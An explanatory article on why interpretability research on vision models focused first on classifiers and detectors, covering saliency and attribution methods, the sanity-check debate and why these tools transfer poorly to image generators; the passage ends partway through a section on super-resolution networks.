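# Why interpretability research studied classifiers and detectors before image generators, and why generated images are hard to judge

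## What classifiers, detectors and image generators take in and give out

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network produces its output. Such explanations are needed because a network learns from examples how to recognise a dog, say, instead of following rules that someone wrote. Engineers choose a network design and a large set of examples, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs are close to what the engineers want. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers only have to design this procedure, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result from it.

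From about 2013 to 2018, most tools for looking inside neural networks were for models that recognise what is in an image. Researchers did far less of this work on models that make images. Both the early focus on recognition and the difficulty of judging generated images depend on what each kind of model takes in, what it gives out, and what its makers can check the output against.

### Who wants an explanation

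*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a person in terms they can understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that many systems don't need it. A machine that sorts letters by postal code needs no explanation, either because its mistakes do little harm or because people have studied the problem long enough to trust the result. Explanations are needed when designers could not fully specify what they wanted from a system. No engineer can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, and a bank may want a fair loan model without having a definition of fairness precise enough to program. Someone then has to examine how the system reaches its results, whether an engineer, a scientist who hopes to learn something from the model, or an applicant whose loan it refused.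 The applicant needs what Doshi-Velez and Kim call a local explanation, which covers a particular decision, while the scientist more often needs a global one, which covers the patterns the model relies on in general.

Much of the early work on large networks addressed the local question, which Sharkey and colleagues phrase as "Why did my model make this particular decision?" They connect a family of explanation methods to it. The wording suits a model that makes a decision, but it is less suited to a model that generates a picture of a beach.

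Researchers use "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) treats them as synonyms, as does much of the literature. *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability* (Lakhani, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reserves "interpretability" for insight into a model's internal mechanisms and uses "explainability" for after-the-fact analysis of its outputs. The broad sense of "interpretability" covers both.

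### Classifiers

A classifier takes in an image and gives out a score for each label on a fixed list. The image reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The best-known list has 1,000 categories and comes from the ImageNet challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the competition in detail. The 2012 edition contained 1,431,167 photographs, and people labelled each one by hand with a single category. That label is the ground truth, the answer fixed in advance that determines whether an output counts as right or wrong.

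During training, the procedure compares the network's scores with the label and changes the weights to raise the labelled category's score relative to the others. Afterwards, the organisers count the network's mistakes on photographs it has never processed, using labels they have kept hidden. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of how researchers test vision models, likens the format to a closed-book exam.

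A photograph with a single label may also show objects that the label doesn't mention. Russakovsky and colleagues describe a picture that shows both a strawberry and an apple but is labelled only "strawberry". A program that answers "apple" has made no real mistake. The organisers therefore let each program name five categories and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched the label (top-5 accuracy). They also tried a stricter count that looked only at the program's most confident answer, and another that penalised confusing a dog with a container ship more heavily than confusing two breeds of dog. All three ranked the competitors in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only the top-5 count. The labels were incomplete, but they existed before any program answered, and a small change in the scoring rule made them usable.

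### Detectors

A detector finds the objects in an image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, a widely used detector that produces this list with a single network. YOLO divides the image into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. For each cell it outputs two candidate boxes, each described by five numbers: the horizontal and vertical position of its centre, its width, its height and a confidence score. It also gives each cell a probability for each of 20 object classes. That makes 2 × 5 + 20 = 30 numbers per cell, or 1,470 for the whole image. The grid yields 98 candidate boxes, and YOLO keeps only those with high enough scores.

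The ground truth for a detector is a set of boxes that people have drawn and labelled. A predicted box almost never coincides with a human one to the pixel, so the check has to allow for near misses. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

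An overlap score of 0 means that the boxes do not overlap, and 1 means that they are identical (*Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*, 2021). The usual threshold is 0.5, which is too strict for small objects. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a 10 × 10 pixel object inside a predicted box of 20 × 20. The prediction is off by about 5 pixels in each dimension, which is the average error of human annotators, yet the overlap is only 100/400 = 0.25. They therefore set the threshold for an object of width $w$ and height $h$ at the smaller of 0.5 and $wh/((w+10)(h+10))$. For the 10 × 10 object the threshold is 0.25, so the box just passes. A second box on the same object counts as an error, as does a box that matches no object.

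Training also uses the human-drawn boxes, though not always with the same formula as testing. Redmon and colleagues add up squared errors in position, size, confidence and class. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a toy detector that outputs only the four coordinates of one box. Training penalises differences between these coordinates and those of the human-drawn box, while testing measures how much the two boxes overlap. The mean overlap on the test images is 0.758.

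Detectors can also be built from classifiers. For YOLO, Redmon and colleagues first spent about a week training 20 convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns) to sort ImageNet photographs into the 1,000 categories. They then added more layers and retrained the whole network to predict boxes around objects.

### Image generators

An image generator takes in a list of random numbers, called the latent vector, and gives out an image. Most current generators also take a prompt, which is a text description of the wanted image, and some take a category label instead. The random numbers let the generator produce more than one image. Without them, a generator given the prompt "a dog on a beach" would return the same image every time.

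*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns a latent vector $z$ into an image $G(z)$ in a single pass. The discriminator $D$ takes in an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training collection rather than the generator. After training, a user can make images without the discriminator by drawing new latent vectors and passing them through the generator. Vectors between two latent vectors tend to give intermediate images. In one example from the paper, a handwritten 1 gradually changed into a 5 as the latent vector moved in a straight line from one point to another.

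The training of a GAN alternates between the two networks, and both steps refer to one quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ stands for a real image. The expression is large when the discriminator gives real images a high probability and generated ones a low probability, so training adjusts $D$ to raise it and $G$ to lower it. In the ideal case, with networks of unlimited capacity, the generator reproduces the distribution of the training images and the discriminator outputs ½ for everything. The overview *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) stresses that the generator has no direct access to real images and learns only through the discriminator. There is no particular photograph that $G(z)$ should match. The label "real" or "generated" records where an image came from, not what it should look like. *Generative Models*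 (2026) says this turns an intractable problem, estimating the distribution of images without labels, into ordinary supervised learning. The discriminator is a classifier with two labels, and it takes the place of the missing ground truth.

A diffusion model makes its image gradually. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), sampling starts from a grid of pure random noise, the same size as the finished image, which serves as the latent vector. At each of 1,000 steps, a network estimates the noise in the grid, and the sampling program removes a portion of that estimate. The program also adds a little fresh noise at every step except the last. A user normally controls the randomness through a seed, a whole number that fixes the output of the random-number generator. Running the same model with the same prompt, settings and seed gives the same image, and changing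 the seed changes the image. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) showed that sampling works without the fresh noise. In the deterministic form of this method, the image depends only on the starting noise, and sampling is 10 to 50 times faster. The prompt influences every step. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), a text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers, and added cross-attention layers let each region of the unfinished image draw on those numbers.

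Training a diffusion model does involve a correct answer, which may seem to contradict the claim that a generator has none. Ho and colleagues take a real image $x_0$, mix it with a known amount of noise $\epsilon$, and penalise the squared difference between the true noise and the network's estimate of it:

$$\left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\; t\right) \right\|^2$$

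The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image remains at step $t$. Training adds noise to a real image, so the procedure can check the estimate against a known answer. When the model is used to generate an image, it starts from pure noise, so there is no original to compare the result with. A caption does not supply one, because a training photograph captioned "a dog on a beach" is only one of countless images that would fit those words equally well.

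Rombach and colleagues also moved the denoising from pixels to a compressed version of the image, because running a network over every pixel hundreds of times is slow. They cite about five days to generate 50,000 images on one graphics processor, or roughly nine seconds per image. In their model, a decoder expands the denoised result into pixels in a single pass. If the compression shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid. They call this compressed space "latent", which is easy to confuse with the latent vector. Lakhani and colleagues distinguish three things that writers on diffusion models call a latent space: the sequence of noisy images, the compressed versions of them, and the activity inside the denoising network.

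### The sizes compared

The contrast is clearer when we count the numbers that go into and come out of each model. The classifier below uses the input size at which Redmon and colleagues pretrained YOLO, and the generator is a diffusion model that works directly on pixels.

| Model | Numbers in | Numbers out | Ground truth for one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier | 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 | 1,000 label scores | one human label |
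| YOLO detector | 448 × 448 × 3 = 602,112 | 7 × 7 × 30 = 1,470 | human boxes with labels |
| Image generator | 786,432 random values, plus a prompt | 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 pixel values | none |

The generator outputs nearly 800 numbers for every one the classifier outputs. The classifier's top answer is one of 1,000 possibilities, whereas there are 256 to the power of 786,432 possible 512 × 512 images if each pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255. That number has about 1.9 million digits.

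These figures overstate the difference somewhat. Nearly all of those images are random noise, neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other, and Rombach and colleagues point out that most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that nobody perceives. A large output is also not necessarily hard to check. A segmentation model, which labels every pixel with the object or material it belongs to, outputs 262,144 labels for a 512 × 512 photograph, but a person can label the same photograph in advance and compare the two sets of labels pixel by pixel. The generator differs from the other models more in the last column of the table than in the third.

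### Exceptions to the early focus

Researchers studied generators in these years, but they studied classifiers more because that was where deep learning was succeeding. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2014 that deep learning's most striking successes had mostly involved models that map a rich input to a class label. They also immediately ran into the problem of judging generated images, and called for more research on evaluating models that can produce samples but cannot compute how probable a given image is.

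By 2018 a few groups were looking inside GANs. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) found units in a generator (single channels of a layer) that correspond closely to kinds of object, and *GAN Lab* (2018) let users experiment interactively with GAN training. Bau and colleagues still judged that GANs "have not been well visualized or understood". Diffusion models and the work on them came later. Lakhani and colleagues searched for interpretability research on diffusion models from January 2020 to March 2025, screened 1,489 records and kept 81 studies.

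## How explanation tools for classifiers and detectors work

An ImageNet classifier gives a photograph 1,000 scores. Most explanation tools take one of these, usually the highest, as the target score and calculate how strongly each part of the photograph affects it. Researchers call the result for each pixel or region an attribution, and a picture of the attributions drawn over the photograph is a saliency map. The tools differ mainly in how they get from the target score to the map.

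### Gradient saliency

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reason from the simplest possible classifier. If the score for "dog" were a weighted sum of the pixel values, the weights would show how much each pixel matters. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

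Here $S_c$ is the score for label $c$, and $w$ is its gradient, a list that holds one number for each pixel value. Each number is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel value changes slightly. Training uses gradients too, though with respect to the weights, and the same procedure (backpropagation, which works backwards from the output layer by layer) yields $w$ in a single pass. A colour pixel has three values, so Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest of the three magnitudes:

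$$M_{ij} = \max_{q \,\in\, \{\text{red, green, blue}\}} \left| w_{ijq} \right|$$

The network computes the score $S_c$ before softmax, the last step, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A label's probability can rise merely because the scores of other labels fall. Simonyan and colleagues mention this problem when discussing a companion technique, which generates an image that maximizes a label's score.

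Human labels made it easy to choose which neuron to study. Simonyan and colleagues point out that they knew which output neuron stood for each category because their network had learned from labelled photographs. An earlier group, whose network had learned without labels, needed a separate set of annotated images to find the neuron that responded to a given category.

To test whether the maps highlighted the right objects, Simonyan and colleagues converted them into bounding boxes and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on more than image labels.

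### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how a score responds to small changes in the input, so it is zero where the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient saliency gives $x$ no credit, even though the output depends only on $x$.

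Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline, which represents the absence of anything to recognise. For photographs the baseline is usually a black image. The method moves from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that each input value has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

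A small example shows the difference from the plain gradient. Take $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(2, 3)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$. The gradient of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, so the plain gradient at this point is $(3, 2)$. On the straight line from the baseline, the inputs are $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$ and the gradient is $(3\alpha, 2\alpha)$. The average of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is ½, which gives

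$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2 \times \tfrac{3}{2} = 3, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 3 \times \tfrac{2}{2} = 3.$$

The two attributions add up to 6, which is the output. The attributions always sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The plain gradients sum to 5, which has no particular meaning. Multiplying each gradient by its input, another common method, gives 6 and 6, which sum to twice the output.

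Real networks have no convenient formula to integrate, so a program adds up the gradients at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the right value. With their summation rule and 20 points, the example above gives 3.15 for each input, or 6.3 in total.

### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Maps made from pixel gradients are often speckled and hard to read. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked instead with the last convolutional layer, where each unit produces a coarse grid of activity. The numbers are high in those regions of the image that contain the pattern the unit detects. In the networks they used, the next step adds up each unit's grid (global average pooling), and the score for a label is a weighted sum of the results. Swapping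 the order of the two sums produces a map:

$$M_c(p) = \sum_k v_{kc}\, a_k(p), \qquad \sum_p M_c(p) = \sum_k v_{kc} \Big(\sum_p a_k(p)\Big) = S_c$$

In this formula, $a_k(p)$ is the activity of unit $k$ at grid position $p$, and $v_{kc}$ is the weight connecting the unit to label $c$. The cells of the class activation map $M_c$ add up exactly to the target score. Each label has its own map. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" was strongest on the round upper part, and the map for "palace" on the flat lower part.

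Most classifiers of the time had further layers between the last convolutional layer and the scores. Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers and retrain, which in most cases cost 1 to 2 percentage points of accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by taking the weights from gradients:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\!\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

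$y^c$ is the target score, $A^k$ is the activity grid of unit $k$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. Suppose one unit responds to pointed ears and has a weight of 0.5 for "cat", and another responds to grass and has a weight of −0.2. A cell where their activities are 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell where their activities are 0 and 5 gets −1, which the formula replaces with 0 because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the regions that raise the score.

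On VGG-16, a widely used classifier, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps were wrong for 56.5% of top answers, compared with 57.2% for class activation mapping and 61.1% for gradient saliency. The Grad-CAM map has only 14 × 14 cells, so it can show that the cat matters and the dog beside it doesn't, but not which stripes on the cat matter. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore multiplied it by a finer map from guided backpropagation, a method that works like gradient saliency but discards negative gradients on the way back. They called the product Guided Grad-CAM. They also note that $y^c$ can be any number that the network computes in a differentiable way, such as the score of a word in a caption, and not only a label's score.

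### Hiding parts of the image

Another family of tools needs no gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered portions of the input image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. A region's attribution is how much the target score falls when that region is hidden. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) describes a typical set-up, in which a grey square of 29 × 29 pixels moves across a 224 × 224 image in steps of 3 pixels. That makes 66 × 66 positions, so a single map takes 4,356 runs of the classifier.

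LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, hides several regions at once. In Agarwal and Nguyen's set-up, it divides the image into about 50 irregular patches of similar pixels, greys out a random selection, and records the target score. After 1,000 trials it fits a simple model to the results, such as a weighted sum with one weight for each patch. Trials that resemble the original image count for more. The simple model's weights are the attributions, and they describe the classifier's behaviour only for images similar to this one.

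The weak point of these methods is the choice of what to put in the hidden region. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's photographs, a classifier gave "freight car" a probability of 0.832. The probability fell to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when the car was left visible but pieces of the background were greyed out. The second drop was larger probably because the classifier had never been trained on anything like a landscape full of grey holes, not because the background mattered far more than the car. Blurring, by contrast, can leave too much of the object recognizable. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, a classifier still named the species correctly in 26.4% of them, compared with 8.9% when they replaced the bird with plausible background from an image generator.

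### D-RISE and the detector's many outputs

All these methods explain one number, but a detector outputs a list of boxes. When part of the image is hidden, boxes move, appear and disappear, so it is unclear which number to follow. The class probability of one box would not be enough, since a user may also want to know why the box is where it is. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) solved this in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* with D-RISE, a method that constructs a target score for detectors.

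It extends *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), a method for classifiers. RISE masks the image at random thousands of times and records the target score each time. The saliency map is the sum of the masks, each weighted by its score. A pixel is bright if the score tended to be high when that pixel was visible.

For a detector, Petsiuk and colleagues first fix the detection to explain, $d_t$, which consists of a box $L_t$ and a list of class probabilities $P_t$. They then run the detector on each masked image and compare every box that it proposes, $d_j$, with this target:

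$$s(d_t, d_j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t\rVert\,\lVert P_j\rVert}\cdot O_j$$

The first factor is the intersection over union of the two boxes. The second is 1 when the class probabilities have the same proportions, and falls towards 0 as they diverge. The third, $O_j$, is the detector's estimate of how likely the proposed box is to contain an object of any kind. The factors are multiplied, so one low value is enough to make the product low. For example, if a masked image yields one proposal with factors 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 and another with 0.3, 1 and 0.9, their similarities are 0.36 and 0.27. D-RISE uses the larger, 0.36, as the weight of that mask. The rest of the procedure is the same as in RISE. With 5,000 masks, explaining an image took about 70 seconds for the YOLOv3 detector and 170 seconds for the Faster R-CNN detector.

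Unlike the boxes, the maps showed which parts of an image the detector relied on. It found skis partly from the ski poles, and a sink partly from a tap outside the sink's box. A user can also supply a box for an object that the detector missed and get a map for it. A gradient method cannot do this, because it works backwards from a score and the detector has not produced one.

### Network Dissection

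Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, analyzes a single unit rather than an output. It needs a collection of images in which people have marked the regions that show things such as lamps, grass and stripes. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019) reports that the collection has 63,305 images, with labels for individual pixels.

A program runs every image through the trained network and records the unit's activity at each position. It then enlarges this grid of activity to the size of the labelled image and applies a high threshold, which leaves a mask of the unit's strongest responses. The next step compares the mask with the labelled regions, using the same overlap measure as for detectors but with the pixels of the whole collection added together:

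$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x \left| M_k(x) \cap L_c(x) \right|}{\sum_x \left| M_k(x) \cup L_c(x) \right|}$$

$M_k(x)$ is the set of pixels in image $x$ where unit $k$'s activation is above its threshold, and $L_c(x)$ is the set that people labelled with concept $c$. The overlap is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one, with each count totalled over all images. If a unit is active on 10,000 pixels in total, lamps cover 12,000, and the two share 4,000, the overlap is 4,000/18,000, or about 0.22. The unit is named after the concept with the largest overlap, if that overlap exceeds a minimum.

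A unit can only receive a name from the list of concepts. The name means only that the unit's activity coincides with a kind of object. To learn whether the network uses the unit, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by switching the unit off and observing the output.

### Two kinds of correctness

When a classifier labels a photograph "wolf", people can check the answer against a human label. They have no such reference for a saliency map, or attribution map, which is meant to show the pixels the classifier relied on. A person can mark where the wolf is but can't know in advance which pixels a particular network will use, because that depends on what the network has learned. Agarwal and Nguyen note that attribution maps have no established ground truth, so researchers use substitutes, such as how well the map fits the object.

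These substitutes can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where integrated gradients also marked part of the leaf. If the classifier really used the leaf, the map is right, but a test that favors maps confined to the butterfly will give it a lower score. Another common test deletes the pixels with the highest attribution and measures how far the classifier's score drops, but this again produces unnatural images. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a faulty attribution method from a faulty network or from the effects of altering the image.

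Sundararajan and colleagues turned instead to axioms, conditions that any reasonable attribution should meet. One axiom is that if the input and the baseline differ in only one value and produce different outputs, that value must get some of the credit. Another is that two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that satisfies a particular set of axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and it supplies new sets of axioms that do identify the method uniquely.

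Axioms narrow the choice of attribution method but don't fully determine it. For the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley–Shubik method, from the economics of cost sharing, gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. The attributions also depend on the baseline. In the earlier example $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, moving the baseline from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ changes them from 3 and 3 to 2 and 3. Both pairs are complete, and nothing about the function makes either one the correct answer.

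### The sanity checks

It may be possible to show that a saliency map is useless even if nobody can show that it is right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. Both destroy what a network has learned and then check whether the map changes.

In the model test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down until every layer was random. In a variant, they randomised a single layer at a time, leaving the others as trained. In the data test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. Such a network can memorise its training images (theirs exceeded 95% accuracy on them), but it does no better than guessing on new ones. They ran the model test on an ImageNet classifier and on smaller networks for handwritten digits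 and items of clothing, and the data test on the smaller networks. They compared maps by eye and with several measures, including rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and near 0 when the orders are unrelated.

Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because in the model test their maps stayed practically the same however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of layers, the map still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled. The rank correlation with the original map remained high when the researchers ignored the signs and dropped to about zero when they kept them.

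"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared the maps from methods that failed its tests with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained network. The output closely resembled some of the maps. An analysis of a network with a single convolutional layer suggests why. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring positions are active. This pattern stays the same across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so even random weights produce a map that shows the edges. A person who sees the outline of a bird in the map may mistake it for evidence that the network recognised the bird.

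### Replies to the sanity checks

The first reply, Sundararajan and Taly's *A Note about* (2018), came before the paper had appeared in its final form. It answered an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, and examined only integrated gradients on handwritten digits. Nearly 80% of the pixels in such an image are black, and with a black baseline those pixels get an attribution of exactly zero from any network, trained or random. The shared zeros alone push the rank correlation close to 1. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, the same as when they multiplied the digit by two unrelated lists of random numbers. When they kept the signs of the attributions, it fell to zero. Adebayo and colleagues addressed these concerns in the later paper, which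 gives results with and without signs. The remaining dispute about integrated gradients is largely about display, because many saliency maps show only magnitudes.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned the images used in the original test. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a random network and a trained one may both respond to it, and even a good method would then produce similar maps for the two. They built tasks that avoided this problem. In one, each image combined pictures from two groups of categories, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first group determined the label. The trained network's maps marked only the espresso, while an untrained network's maps marked both halves. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, did as well here as gradient saliency. Yona and Greenfeld could tell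 that the maps were correct because they had designed the task so that only one object mattered, but researchers normally can't check maps this way.

Failing the randomisation test may therefore reflect the task. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that passing it may not mean much either. A map of pure random noise does very well, because two samples of noise never resemble each other. The test therefore favours methods with noisy maps, including plain gradients. Binder and colleagues also found that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. In their comparison, guided backpropagation did worse than gradients and integrated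 gradients on the randomisation test, but clearly better on a test that hides parts of the image. They concluded that the randomisation test is unsuitable for ranking methods.

Neither Yona and Greenfeld nor Binder and colleagues dispute the principle behind the checks, that a map must depend on the network to explain it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, treats the two tests as necessary but not sufficient, which seems right as long as the test images and the similarity measure suit the purpose. Researchers have extended the checks to detectors. Petsiuk and colleagues found that D-RISE maps became unintelligible when they randomised the detector's weights, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to a set of detectors and saliency methods.

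### Which tools are still in use

Several of these tools were still in everyday use in 2026. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares integrated gradients, RISE, occlusion and a form of Grad-CAM on medical images. Integrated gradients also has a use beyond explaining classifiers. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (Ristori, Bindini and colleagues, 2026) uses it to help grade image generators.

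Randomisation checks have also become routine. *FedXCrop* (2026) describes a crop disease classifier and tests two kinds of map on 40 photographs from its apple classes. After the researchers randomised the final layer, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image. The SmoothGrad figure fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only after they randomised earlier layers too. SmoothGrad also pointed to the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM, but *FedXCrop* advises caution about this result because much of its map reflects the image rather than what the classifier learned.

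Researchers now choose their similarity measures with the earlier criticism in mind. *Playing the network backward* (2026) keeps the model test but leaves out one of the measures Adebayo and colleagues used, citing Binder and colleagues. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) runs the test only as a complement to others. The choice of measure can change the result. In the *qZACH-ViT* figures for medical images, RISE maps after complete randomisation were almost identical to the originals by one measure, although the ranking of the image patches had deteriorated.

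*On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) lists LIME, RISE and D-RISE among the popular methods for explaining detectors. It notes that LIME and RISE explain the label of a detection but not the position of its box. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for detectors, also includes RISE.

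## Why these tools do not transfer directly to image generators

Selvaraju and colleagues noted that Grad-CAM can explain any number that a network computes in a differentiable way. The red value of one generated pixel is such a number, so it is mathematically possible to apply the classifier tools to an image generator. But a generator outputs hundreds of thousands of these numbers, and explaining any one of them reveals almost nothing about the picture.

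### No ready target score

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* that an attribution method has to select one component of the output before it can start. This is easy with a classifier, because the user can choose the correct label, if it is known, or the label with the highest score. They studied encoders, networks that turn an input into a list of numbers for other programs to use. None of those numbers corresponds to a quantity the user knows, and they saw no principled way to choose among them. In a generated image, the red value of a pixel does have a familiar meaning, but explaining why one pixel is red does not explain why there is a dog in the picture.

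The sum of all the pixel values is a single number, but it measures brightness. Mirroring a picture of a white dog on a dark lawn doesn't change the sum, and neither does replacing the dog with a white sheep of the same size and shade. The derivatives of the sum show which inputs make the picture lighter or darker.

The alternative is to explain every pixel value separately. One label score of a classifier has one derivative for each value in a 224 × 224 colour image. For a GAN that makes a 512 × 512 colour image from a latent vector of 512 numbers, each of the 786,432 output values has 512 derivatives:

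$$1 \times 150{,}528 = 150{,}528 \qquad\qquad 786{,}432 \times 512 = 402{,}653{,}184$$

The second number is about 2,700 times the first. A diffusion model that works directly on pixels starts from noise with as many values as the image, which raises the count to about 618 billion.

The classifier has far fewer derivatives to examine than the GAN mostly because its user chooses a single label. All 1,000 label scores together have 150,528,000 derivatives, and the GAN's table is only 2.7 times as large. The GAN's table isn't especially hard to compute either. Backpropagation would need one pass for each of the 786,432 outputs, but working forwards from the inputs takes 512 passes, and the result fills about 1.6 gigabytes. The classifier's main advantage is that its user can ask a sensible question about one output and ignore the other 999.

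Crabbé and van der Schaar found a way to avoid the choice. They fix the output for the original input $x$, use its values as weights, and explain the weighted sum:

$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, f_j(\tilde{x})$$

Here $f_j$ is the $j$-th output and $\tilde{x}$ is the input that the attribution method varies. The sum combines all the outputs into one number, so the method runs once. The weighting makes sense for encoders, where an inactive neuron usually outputs zero and drops out of the sum. Applied to pixels, the same formula would give white pixels the highest weight and black pixels none, so the explanation of a picture of a black cat would ignore the cat's pixels.

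*On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI* (Manduchi, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) notes that existing interpretability methods are often ill-suited to generative models, at least partly because the outputs are complex and high-dimensional. The derivative counts suggest that the number of dimensions matters less than the fact that no single dimension represents anything in the picture.

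### Local attribution maps

A super-resolution network enlarges a small photograph and fills in the missing detail. Like an image generator, it outputs an image, but its input is a real photograph instead of random numbers. It can also be tested against a ground truth, because a researcher can shrink a photograph and compare the enlargement with the original. Studying these networks therefore shows how much trouble an image output causes by itself. Gu and Dong (2020) examined such networks in *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps* and knew of no earlier attempt to explain them, although gradient saliency for classifiers was already seven years old.

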